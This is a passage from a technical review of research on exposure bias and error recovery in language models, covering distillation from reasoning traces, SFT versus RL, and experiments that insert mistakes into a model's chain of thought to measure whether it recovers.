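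The ratio can also hide harm, because the same added error gives a lower ratio in a weaker student. An increase in error from 0.40 on the teacher's text to 0.41 on the student's own text gives a ratio of 1.025, while an increase from 0.02 to 0.03 in a better student gives 1.5. The 4-layer student was much weaker than its teacher, so a low ratio is less reassuring. He et al. also note that a model that ignored its prefix altogether would show no exposure bias.

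### An excess that grew with length

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion. They started from the T²e limit in the theory of imitation learning. Their measure adds up the model's error over all the tokens of its own text. It then gives the excess over the total that the model would have reached if its error had stayed as low as it was on human text:

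excess = (total error on own text − l × e) / (l × e)

where l is the number of tokens and e the average error per token on human text. The model was GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, which continued 20,000 Wikipedia passages to a length of up to 512 tokens. As the standard of correctness, Arora and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with further training on Wikipedia.

The excess grew almost in proportion to length. Arora and colleagues describe the growth of the total error as near-quadratic, but the total was far below the theoretical limit. They report an excess of 61% when the model chose the most probable token at every step. If this figure is for texts of 512 tokens, the total error was about 820 times the error per token, while the theoretical limit is 512², or about 262,000 times.

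Adding 1 to the excess gives a ratio of the same kind as the one that He and colleagues measured between their two transformers, so the results can stand side by side:

| | He and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 4-layer transformer trained on the reference model's text | GPT-2, without further training on Wikipedia |
| Reference for correct probabilities | 16-layer transformer | GPT-2 with further training on Wikipedia |
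| Length | Prefixes of 20 to 60 words | Texts of up to 512 tokens |
| Where they measured the error | At the next word after the prefix | Summed over the whole text |
| Measure of error per token | Has a maximum | Has no maximum |
| Extra error on own text, ordinary sampling | 0.1% to 2.7% | 39% |
| Growth with length | None found | Nearly proportional |

Length explains much of the disagreement. If an excess of 39% at 512 tokens had grown linearly, it would have been only about 5% at 60 tokens, which is still more than He and colleagues found. The measure of error probably contributes too, because Arora and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can increase greatly because of a single token to which the model gives almost no probability.

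The comparison between GPT-2 and its Wikipedia-trained version also mixes exposure bias with a difference in subject matter. The tested GPT-2 had not trained on the reference model's text or been adapted to Wikipedia. As it generated more text, it may have drifted towards the style of its own training data, where the two models disagree more. This drift would raise the measured error even if the model handled its own text well. The transformers of He and colleagues avoid this problem because the smaller one learned only from the larger one's output.

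The excess depended strongly on how tokens were chosen. It was 61% when the model always took the most probable token, 39% with ordinary sampling, and 25% with sampling that favoured less likely tokens. Arora and colleagues conclude that accumulated error, rather than the model's error per token, explains the poor text that GPT-2 produces when it always takes the most probable token. In that setting, about 90% of its four-token sequences were repeats, compared with 3% in human text. These loops show a model failing on its own output, but it may be continuing a pattern in its earlier text rather than reacting to unfamiliar prefixes.

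The study also found that a model's usual test score on human text is a poor measure of this problem. Across lengths, that score correlated almost perfectly with the error per token on human text (0.9997) but only weakly with the average error on the model's own text (0.40).

### Long reasoning traces

Reasoning traces are a harder test than encyclopedia prose because they are longer and end in an answer that is right or wrong. In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a student, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on traces from two teachers, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b. They compared the student's next-token probabilities after its own prefixes with its probabilities after the teacher's prefixes. The two sets of probabilities differed more as the traces grew longer, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that errors accumulate.

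However, their measurement shows that the two contexts differ, not that either contains an error. Two correct solutions to the same problem also diverge. By token 3,000, one may be checking a result while the other is still setting up an equation, so any competent model would predict different next tokens. The teacher's probabilities diverged in the same way between the two kinds of prefix, so the growing divergence is not specific to the student. Comparing two separate teacher traces for each problem would show how much divergence is normal.

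The student was also less confident than the teacher about the next token on the teacher's traces. Exposure bias cannot explain that gap, because the student had trained on prefixes of this kind. Insufficient capacity or training is a more likely cause.

Wang and colleagues developed a training method that keeps the student's faulty steps in the examples and follows them with the teacher's correction. When they left out the faulty steps, the share of correct answers fell from 34.2% to 32.1% on AIME 2024 and from 31.7% to 29.6% on AIME 2025. Each test has 30 problems with eight attempts at each, so each drop amounts to five fewer correct answers in 240 attempts. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the score fell from 85.6% to 83.6%. All three drops are consistent with exposure bias, but they are small.

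Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, ruled out unfamiliar questions as an explanation by having a student answer the questions it had trained on. They did this while developing a small reasoning model, DASD-4B-Thinking, and stopped each answer at 1.5 times the length of the teacher's. The student reached this limit more often when the teacher's answer was longer. When they built the final model, about 15,000 of 50,000 answers reached the limit.

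This shows that the student departs from its teacher even on familiar questions. But an answer that runs too long is not necessarily wrong. Questions with long answers are also usually harder, so a student too small to handle hard questions would produce the same pattern.

Yan and colleagues then tried a remedy. They cut the student's overlong answers at a random point, had the teacher complete them, and trained the student on 7,700 of the results and 20,000 ordinary teacher traces. Its AIME 2024 score stayed at 83.3%, and its AIME 2025 score rose from 74.2% to 74.8%. In another version, they masked out the student's own part so that it trained only on the teacher's completions, and the scores fell to 80.8% and 72.3%. Yan and colleagues attribute the drop to removing the student's own text from training. However, masked text usually still serves as the prefix. If it did here, the method was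 close to what DAgger prescribes, and exposure bias alone would not predict the drop, because the student still saw its own prefixes.

The same remedy raised the final model's scores on five tests by 0.3 to 0.9 points. The student had already reached 87.7% on AIME 2024 by copying alone, with a limit of 102,400 tokens per answer. Either exposure bias was lowering this student's scores only slightly, or about 12,700 corrected examples were too few to remove it.

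### When earlier errors invite new ones

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether mistakes in a model's earlier output make new ones more likely. Models were given a dictionary that assigned common words whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total without writing out any working. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

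All except the smallest models were almost perfect in the first turn, but their accuracy per turn then declined. Either the length of the conversation or the errors in it could have caused the decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with a history in which they controlled the share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting value even after a history without errors, so length caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals rose, an effect they named self-conditioning.

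Larger models stayed accurate over more turns. The largest ones without a thinking mode, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the ability that lets models learn a task from examples in the prompt also makes them continue a pattern of mistakes.

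They treat self-conditioning as similar to exposure bias but distinct. Their experiment only partly supports the distinction, because a long series of wrong sums is probably also unusual in training data. A history of correct answers in an unfamiliar format would test the effect of unfamiliarity alone.

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, which write a trace before each answer, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Step-by-step reasoning alone does not explain this, since models without a thinking mode still got worse when prompted to use it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may have trained the models to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. They also suggest that removing the traces of earlier turns may have protected the models, since each turn then starts with fresh reasoning.

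The evidence for the second explanation is more direct. The thinking models' traces did not refer to their earlier answers, and removing the earlier history also reduced self-conditioning in models without a thinking mode. The role of RL is less certain, partly because Yan and colleagues list Qwen3 among the model families trained with on-policy distillation. A model that ignores its earlier answers is not affected by the errors in them, so it does not need to correct them. It has no such protection within a single trace, because its wrong steps stay in the prefix.

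## What a student learns from traces that contain the teacher's own corrections

Imitation learning theory usually assumes an expert that makes no mistakes, so the expert's demonstrations never show how to recover from one. Traces from RL-trained models contain mistakes, doubts and returns to earlier steps. A student trained on these traces sees examples of recovery, but only from the teacher's mistakes.

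Suppose a teacher writes "7 × 12 = 74. Wait, that should be 84. 84 − 29 = 55." This trace passes a filter for correct answers. SFT on this trace makes the student more likely to start a correction after "7 × 12 = 74", but also more likely to write 74 after "7 × 12 =".

Keeping only correct traces removes the teacher's failed recoveries. Suppose the teacher makes one mistake in each of 20 traces out of 100, corrects 16 of those mistakes, and gets the other 80 traces right. Filtering leaves 96 traces, and all 16 mistakes that remain are corrected. A student that matched this data exactly would recover more reliably than its teacher.

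The teacher's corrections show the student how to recover only from the kinds of mistakes the teacher makes. A teacher with 671 billion parameters may abandon an unpromising line of algebra, while a student with 1.5 billion may drop a minus sign. The student may learn a general habit of checking, or only what the teacher tends to write after the teacher's typical mistakes. The same uncertainty applies to training on mistakes that researchers insert on purpose. A teacher that recovers badly may also pass on that weakness.

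### A maze with dead ends

In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) proved that the difference between golden traces, which have no mistakes or detours, and traces with detours can be very large. (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards, which includes RL on final answers.) They model reasoning as a walk through a graph, where each move along an edge is a reasoning step and a wrong branch is an approach that fails.

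The walk starts at a source and reaches a fork with W branches. Each branch is a chain of K "diamonds" that ends in a leaf, and one of the leaves is the target. A diamond is a pair of nodes joined by L parallel edges, and a single edge connects each diamond to the next. The model picks its next edge using only the last edge it travelled and the direction it was going. It learned the map in pretraining, so it gives equal probability to every edge at its current node, including the one it came by.

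Further training can then change four probabilities:

| Situation | Desired move | After pretraining | After SFT on golden traces | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for the leaf, entering a diamond | Cross it | L/(L+1) | 1 | 1 |
| Heading for the leaf, leaving a diamond | Go on to the next | 1/(L+1) | 1 | 1 |
| Heading for the fork, entering a diamond | Cross it | L/(L+1) | L/(L+1) | 1 |
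| Heading for the fork, leaving a diamond | Go on towards the fork | 1/(L+1) | 1/(L+1) | 1 |

Golden traces follow the shortest path from the source to a leaf, so none of them contains a move back towards the fork. The loss has no term for such moves, and their probabilities stay as they were after pretraining.

In a wrong branch this is ruinous. To get out, the model has to pass 2K nodes in a row without turning round. If it does turn, it runs all the way back to the leaf, because SFT has made every forward move certain. A retreat from the leaf to the fork succeeds with probability

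(L / (L+1)²)^K

so with five parallel edges the model needs 7.2^K attempts on average. After RL, the model goes to the end of a wrong branch once, comes straight back and chooses again at the fork.

Wei and Kim state that the expected time grows in proportion to W × L^K after SFT on golden traces and to W × K after RL. However, their proof shows only that L^K is a lower bound. When the number of parallel edges is fixed, the time after SFT grows faster than L^K. In the example, it grows as 7.2^K rather than 5^K. The table gives the average number of steps to the target, calculated from the probabilities above with five parallel edges in each diamond.

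| Training | 3 branches of 3 diamonds | 15 branches of 15 diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 438 | About 50,000 |
| Pretraining, then SFT on golden traces | About 3,200 | About 430 trillion |
| Pretraining, then RL | 36 | 900 |
| Pretraining, then SFT on the RL model's traces | 36 | 900 |

Wei and Kim's simulation of RL on the larger graph also settled at 900 steps.

SFT on golden traces leaves the model far slower than pretraining alone, although it doesn't make a retreat less likely at any node. The pretrained model wavers in both directions, so if it turns back toward the leaf during a retreat, it often resumes the retreat after a few steps. SFT removes the wavering on the way to the leaf, so after the same wrong turn the fine-tuned model goes all the way back to the leaf and has to start the retreat again. In one run out of W, it enters the right branch at once and takes the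 shortest possible path.

### How RL finds the way back

The RL model trains without labels for the right moves. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the target, minus a penalty for every step. In the proof, each attempt continues until it reaches the target, so every attempt earns the 1 and rewards differ only by the attempt's length. With unlimited time and no penalty, all attempts would earn the same reward and RL would have nothing to learn from. Wei and Kim expect a cap on the length of attempts to work as well as the penalty, and a simulation that combined a cap with a very small penalty produced the same behaviour.

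Early in training, a model can briefly get worse at retreating from the middle of a branch. If it is heading toward the fork, it may be returning from a dead end or may have accidentally turned around in the right branch, and it can't tell which from the last edge alone. As RL makes the forward moves reliable, accidental turns disappear, and heading toward the fork becomes a good sign that the branch is wrong.

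Wei and Kim's final theorem concerns a pretrained model trained by SFT on the finished RL model's traces. These traces include trips to the end of wrong branches and back, so the loss has terms for all four kinds of move, and the student becomes as fast as its teacher without ever training on its own text. In this setting, a student needs training text that covers the way back, whoever wrote it. Partial coverage also helps. In simulations with six branches of six diamonds, the average time fell as Wei and Kim gave the student the right move in a larger share of the situations that face the fork.

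### What the maze leaves out

Recovery is easier to teach in the maze than in text for three reasons. First, a leaf has only one exit, so the model turns back without having to recognise that it has gone wrong, whereas an error in text such as "7 × 12 = 74" looks like any other sum. The theorem therefore covers how a model corrects mistakes, but not how it recognises them. Second, every branch leads back to the fork, so every mistake can be undone. Third, the student and teacher have the same form and go wrong in the same branches, so the student cannot make new kinds of mistakes.

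Golden traces are also at a disadvantage because the model's choice at the fork does not depend on which leaf is the target. They therefore cannot teach the model to pick the right branch, which is much of the purpose of worked solutions.

The model also has no memory. Wei and Kim show that if a search program stops it from travelling the same edge twice in the same direction, the search time after SFT on golden traces drops to the order of W × K × L, only L times as long as after RL. A real student trained on clean solutions could also use its prefix to avoid repeating steps, which might eliminate the exponential gap.

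### Phrases of doubt and actual repairs

The maze's traces contain only useful returns, while those of real models also contain phrases of doubt that lead to no correction. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first and final answers in traces from eight models and found that most reflection after the first answer confirmed it. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that reflection does not reliably correct errors. A student trained on such traces copies many checks that find nothing to correct, so it could learn to write "let me check" without learning to check.

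Even so, copied habits can help later RL. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models of similar size on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After the same RL procedure, Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B only 30%. Before RL, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama did.

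Before RL, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown traces that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen habits. With traces that included backtracking, Llama caught up with Qwen during RL. It did just as well when all the traces ended in wrong answers. When the traces were the same length but consisted of placeholder tokens, its score stayed at 30–35%, so neither correct solutions nor extra length explains the gain. When the traces displayed all four habits under study, RL strengthened backtracking and verification, while setting subgoals and working backwards from the target faded.

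More general text had a similar effect. Gandhi and colleagues collected mathematical web documents that contained these habits and had a model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. Further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the result let Llama match Qwen in RL, while pretraining on a control set with few of the habits did not.

A student can therefore learn the form of correction from another model's text, and RL then turns it into higher scores. The headline scores came after RL, so they don't measure how well the copied habits worked on their own. Mistakes are also easy to recognize in Countdown, because a failed attempt visibly misses the target number.

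### Counting corrections in physics problems

Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, compared how often a model corrects itself after RL and after SFT. They trained two copies of the 7-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, one by RL on final answers and the other by SFT on correct traces from Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both copies trained on the same set of synthetic problems. The researchers sampled 100 attempts at each of 80 test problems and searched the attempts for 13 patterns of corrective language, such as "Wait, no" and "I made a mistake".

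| | Starting model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 80 test problems | 39.4% | 54.1% | 58.4% |
| Accuracy on problems adapted from physics papers | 19.1% | 25.0% | 19.5% |
| Corrections per correct attempt | 12.9 | 20.6 | 10.4 |
| Corrections per incorrect attempt | 31.4 | 27.7 | 19.9 |
| Corrections per attempt, overall | 24.2 | 23.9 | 14.4 |
| Average length in tokens | 7,148 | 7,136 | 8,361 |

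The starting model had no RL training, yet it wrote about 24 corrections per attempt. Copying a teacher's traces therefore seems to teach a student to produce the form of correction often, although Qwen models also correct themselves to some extent without such training. Further SFT on another teacher's traces cut the number of corrections per attempt by 40%, even though the attempts became longer.

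Woodward and colleagues conclude that SFT suppresses self-correction, while RL shifts it towards problems that the model can solve. The claim about RL needs some care because correct attempts grew from 3,594 to 5,399 tokens after RL, while corrections per 1,000 tokens hardly changed, rising from 3.6 to 3.8. The RL model also solved more problems, and the newly solved ones were probably harder and took longer. Comparing only problems that both models usually solve would be more informative.

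The drop after SFT is clearer, since corrections per 1,000 tokens roughly halved, but its cause is uncertain. If the teacher, like the starting model, corrects itself more often when it fails, keeping only correct traces removed much of its backtracking, and the student may have matched the remaining traces. The search patterns could also miss some of the ways the new teacher expresses a correction.

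The SFT model corrected itself least but did best on problems like those in its training data. On the problems from physics papers, it gained almost nothing, while the RL model gained six points. This would be consistent with a student that had learned its teacher's solution paths but not how to recover when it reached an unfamiliar state. However, the two training methods differ in many other ways, and the counts don't show which corrections fixed an actual error.

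### Traces within the student's reach

In the physics study, the student improved most when it trained on traces from the teacher that was weakest at solving the problems. SFT on traces from Qwen3-30B-A3B brought the student to 58.4%, compared with 50.4% for gpt-oss-120B and 47.3% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Woodward and colleagues suggest that the smaller teacher's traces were closest in length and style to the student's own writing, while the larger models may reason in steps too complex for the student to reproduce.

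A teacher's corrections can be out of reach in the same way. Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, therefore select corrections according to the student's own probabilities. The student first attempts each problem several times, and its pattern of failure determines what the teacher has to write:

- If at least 60% of the attempts fail and at least 80% of the wrong ones give the same answer, the teacher writes corrections that attack that misconception from different angles.
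- If at least 60% fail but the wrong answers vary more, the teacher writes complete, structured solutions.
- If fewer than 60% fail, the teacher changes as little as possible at the point of the mistake.

The teacher reads one of the student's wrong attempts, keeps any correct opening and writes several continuations. The method discards those with wrong answers. It scores each of the others by

(1/n) × Σᵢ log π(cᵢ | q, p, c₁ … cᵢ₋₁)

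where q is the question, p the opening that the teacher kept, c₁ to cₙ the tokens of the first eight sentences of the continuation, and π the student's probability. The continuation with the highest score becomes the training example. In the egg problem, "7 × 10 = 70 and 7 × 2 = 14, so 84" would probably beat "12² − 5 × 12 = 84", although both are correct. Later sentences don't count, because once the solution is back on course they are easy to continue whichever correction came before.

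In 90% of the training examples, the student's own complete wrong attempt is followed by a short reflection and the corrected solution. As in DAgger, the teacher corrects mistakes that the student made. Zhu and colleagues report that, for both students they trained, this method had the highest average accuracy on five mathematics tests among the methods they compared.

Those results concern accuracy. The opening p stops just before the mistake, so the score reflects how likely the student is to take a right step instead of the wrong one. It does not measure recovery after the mistake, and the same correction may be much less likely once "74" is in the prefix.

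### Prefix recovery

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures "prefix recovery", a potentially confusing name for a student's success in completing a solution that is correct so far. The student sees the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a verified solution and continues it four times from each point. The score is the share of those 12 continuations that end in the right answer.

On the same 1,000 solutions, prefix recovery rose from 71.0% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 85.5% at 1.7 billion and 91.9% at 4 billion. Most of the improvement came from solutions that were hard for the smallest model to continue, where prefix recovery rose from 48.0% to 84.8%. On the rest, it rose from 94.0% to 99.1%. Small students may therefore be unable to use some correct traces, which supports choosing training examples to suit the student. Part of a high score may reflect easy problems,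 because the measure includes no attempts that start from the question alone.

Prefix recovery uses prefixes without errors, so it does not test whether the student can recover from one. A student could continue every correct prefix successfully and still, after writing "7 × 12 = 74", subtract 29 from 74 instead of correcting the product. The same procedure would test error recovery if the prefix ended with that wrong product. Like E_teacher in the measure of exposure bias, prefix recovery tests the student on text it did not write.

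## Tests that plant a mistake in a model's reasoning

To find out whether a model can recover from an error, researchers usually put one into its reasoning and check whether it still reaches the right answer. Natural mistakes are harder to study, because someone has to find each one first. The basic test has five steps:

1. Choose a problem that the model solves on its own.
2. Cut its reasoning trace at some point.
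3. Insert a mistake there.
4. Let the model continue from the altered prefix as if it had written all of it.
5. Check the final answer.

In the egg problem, the model might write "7 × 12 =" and the experimenter would add "74". If the model then reaches 55, it has recovered, and if it reaches 45, it has not. The recovery rate is the share of such runs that end in the correct answer.

Published recovery rates range from under 10% to over 99%. Several design choices contribute to this spread:

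- The error may come from a program, from another model or from the tested model itself. Some tests insert a distraction instead of a mistake, as Li and Goyal's does.
- An early error has little correct reasoning before it, while a late one leaves less of the solution to spoil.
- The error may sit in the model's own reasoning or in the user's message. Chat models can tell these apart, because special markers in the input show who wrote each part.
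- The experimenter may sample one continuation or several, and may count a problem as solved after one success, a majority or a full set.

The scoring rule alone can greatly change the result. A model that recovers in 80% of its continuations on every problem scores 80% with one continuation per problem. With eight continuations, it scores almost 100% if one must be right, 94% if at least five must be right, and 17% if all eight must be right.

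Most companies do not let users insert text into the reasoning of their closed models, so nearly all the results come from open models released in 2024 and 2025. These models are weaker than the best systems of 2026.

### Nine reasoning models that mostly recover

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran a large test of this kind on nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including several student models that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces. They used 600 problems from mathematics competitions, 231 from science and 326 from logic, and every model had already solved all of them.

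The researchers cut each model's own correct trace after about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length and made one of seven changes:

| Kind of change | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Harmless | Had another model write the next step |
| Harmless | Had another model paraphrase all the reasoning so far |
| Noise | Filled a third of the last step with random characters |
| Noise | Replaced the last step with a paragraph from Wikipedia |
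| Misleading | Added a wrong reasoning step |
| Misleading | Added an invented mathematical fact |
| Misleading | Replaced the last step with the start of a trace on an unrelated topic |

Each model continued each altered trace eight times, producing 2.9 million total continuations. The main score was the share of altered traces for which at least five of the eight continuations were correct.

Most models scored close to 100% on most changes. The smallest, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was the weakest, and early changes did more harm than late ones. The two strongest models stayed above 99% after five planted wrong steps, separated by some of their own reasoning. In a typical recovery, R1's 14-billion-parameter student came to a Wikipedia passage about slavery, wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number, and went back to solving that problem.

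These scores probably overstate recovery from errors. The majority rule hides occasional failures, and some of the planted errors may not be errors. In von Recum and colleagues' example problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number n gives a number 12 less than 9n. Their example of a wrong step describes the new number as 500 + n and as 12 less than 9n. Both descriptions are correct and lead to the answer, 64. Their example of an invented fact, a rule for multiplying any two-digit number by 9, is clearly false.

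Recovery also made the traces longer. The table shows the change in length compared with the original trace, leaving out the inserted text:

| Model | Wrong step | Wikipedia paragraph | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +32% | +665% | −37% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +10% | +54% | −62% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | +9% | +53% | −22% |
| QwQ-32B | +16% | +167% | −44% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | +18% | +158% | +238% |
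| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | +390% | +625% | +331% |

Irrelevant text lengthened the traces far more than a wrong step did. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is an exception to most of these patterns. Its traces became about five times as long even after a harmless step from another model, so correcting errors can't explain all of the extra length.

### Doubt and paraphrasing

Models often wrote something like "wait" or "let me check" just after a change to their reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues had a language model label whether each of the next 20 sentences expressed doubt. In undisturbed traces, 15.3% of sentences did. The share rose sharply after noise and misleading changes, then returned to normal within about five sentences.

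Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. Only 6.8% of sentences in the paraphrased text contained doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, with doubt in 7.6% of their own sentences. Seven of the nine models wrote shorter traces. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, although it was supposed to preserve the content. The researchers compared 100 paraphrases with their originals by hand to check whether it did.

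They conclude that doubt is a central mechanism of recovery. The paraphrasing result fits this, but paraphrasing changes more than the amount of doubt. The polished text may also look like a nearly finished solution, which would lead the model to stop early.

As a more direct test, the researchers added "Wait" immediately after each change in the logic problems. The score rose by 20.5 points after an unrelated opening at the 10% mark, but by less than one point after a wrong step at any position. The test gives little evidence that doubt helps models correct errors, although they already recovered from most wrong steps and so had little room to improve. It gives much better evidence that doubt helps a model return to its problem after a digression.

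### Changing the model that continues

Von Recum and colleagues also had one model continue another model's altered trace, with the change 30% of the way through. The scores are again the percentage of traces with at least five correct continuations out of eight.

| Model that continued the trace | Trace by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Trace by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Trace by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
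| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1 | 98.4 | 99.3 |

When QwQ-32B took over from the smallest model, the score rose from 65.3% to 97.1%. When the smallest model took over from QwQ-32B, it reached only 67.1%. The smallest model's prefixes therefore rarely prevented a correct answer, and most of its failures came from what it wrote after the change. Some of these failures may be unrelated to the change, because a weak model that solves a problem once won't necessarily solve it again.

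R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B learned from the same R1 traces, yet the table shows a gap of almost 29 points between their scores on their own traces. Neither model was trained on its own outputs, so such training can't explain the gap. The 8B model is only about five points behind QwQ-32B, which has four times as many parameters and was trained with RL.

### The same mistake from the user and from the model

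A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge or because it doesn't use knowledge it has. To separate these explanations, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In the paper's simplest example, the error is 1 + 1 = 3. The model corrected the user, but when the error was in its own reply, it ended the reply there.

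Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when a mistake is in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that reaches the right answer in 60% of cases when the user made the mistake, but in 21% when the mistake is in its own reply, has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The test covered trivial questions, school arithmetic with inserted errors, and harder problems with real mistakes made by language models.

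These models could often correct the error, since they did so when it was in the user's message. It is less clear why they failed to correct it in their own replies. After a user's message, the model starts a new reply and can solve the problem from the beginning, whereas a wrong answer in its own reply may look like a natural place to stop. Tsui notes that his design can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

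Reasoning models had almost no blind spot, and some corrected their own mistakes slightly more often than the user's. R1's students are the most informative case because they learned only by copying R1. The table gives results on the school arithmetic problems, with the blind spot of an ordinary Llama chat model of the same size in the last column.

| Model | Correct, error in user's message | Correct, error in own reply | Blind spot | Blind spot of ordinary Llama |
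|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 69.2% | 59.9% | 13% | 97% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 88.9% | 91.6% | −3% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after SFT on 5,306 reasoning traces | 55.6% | 36.3% | 35% | 97% |

The model in the last row is Tsui's own. Over 98% of its training traces were not about mathematics, so it probably learned a general habit of correction rather than the arithmetic it needed. Tsui attributes the blind spot to ordinary training data. In five common sets of chat examples, the median example contained none of the words he counted as markers of correction, such as "Wait" and "However". The median example contained 30 of them in one large set of reasoning traces and 170 in another.

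This is good evidence that training on another model's traces can teach a student to correct planted errors without training on its own text. However, on the trivial questions, R1-Distill-Llama-8B corrected only 46% of the errors in its own reply, compared with 91% of the same errors when they came from users.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error had nearly the same effect as reasoning training. It reduced the blind spot of the 14 ordinary models by 89.3% on average. The next table gives average accuracy with the error in the model's own reply:

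| Ordinary model and its reasoning counterpart | Ordinary model | Ordinary model with "Wait" | Reasoning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking off and on | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

The Qwen3 rows compare the same parameters in two modes, so differences in size or knowledge can't explain the gap. But every prefix in this test contains an error, so "Wait" is always appropriate. A model that rechecked every step would do well here but waste a lot of computation on correct solutions. An experimenter who adds "Wait" has also recognized the error for the model, which then only has to correct it.

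Tsui compared the internal activity of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, when an error was the user's and when it was their own, and found a consistent difference. Shifting the activity towards the pattern for user errors made the models correct more of the errors planted in their own output. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activity in that direction, so "Wait" probably works in another way.

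### Openings from which models do not recover

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, found much poorer recovery, in part with the same models. They tested five of R1's students, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on four kinds of unhelpful text:

- rambling with no information about the problem
- a solution to an unrelated question
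- a solution to a slightly altered version of the question
- a wrong solution to the question itself, written by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B

The models first had to judge whether such a text was helpful. Most recognised the first three kinds well, and larger models did better. The models were much worse at recognising wrong solutions, and did worse at this than at solving the problems themselves.

Yang and colleagues then placed the same texts at the start of the models' own reasoning. Accuracy fell for every kind of text, and in the worst case a model lost 92% of its original accuracy. Large models could identify an unrelated solution almost perfectly when asked, but they usually continued it when it appeared in their own reasoning.

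When the students' reasoning began with the first 10% of an unrelated solution, the smallest student scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. The researchers found similar patterns in two other model families, one trained by SFT and one by RL. They also read 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter student. In 29, the model stopped at least once to question its reasoning, but it checked details of the unrelated problem and didn't notice it was solving the wrong one.

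An instruction to look for mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 points. Ending the inserted text with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when that text was a wrong solution or a complete solution to an altered question. Even with this ending, accuracy in these two cases was at most about half of what it was without inserted text.

The contrast with von Recum's results probably comes from the prefix. Von Recum and colleagues changed one step in a trace that the model had begun correctly, so the model could use its earlier work to get back to the problem. Yang's models had only the question and the foreign opening. The full-length texts also ended in a finished answer, after which a model may stop. Von Recum and colleagues consider Yang's version less realistic and closer to an attack on the model. Yang's version still shows that recovery depends on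 having some correct reasoning to return to.

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, built a test called LaBoR from a model's own wrong openings. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote up to eight openings for each of 100 competition problems. The researchers kept those that led it to a wrong answer, then removed any from which either this model or the 14-billion-parameter student recovered. This left 53 problems, each with one wrong opening. The openings averaged 1,355 tokens.

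They gave these openings to eight reasoning models. Qwen3-235B-A22B was unaffected, but the other seven scored 3.7 to 11.4 points lower than without an opening, a difference of only about two to six of the 53 problems. These drops are small given that the researchers had chosen errors that two models failed to correct. One reason may be that the problems were very hard, so the models had few correct answers to lose. The best model solved only 47.2% of them.

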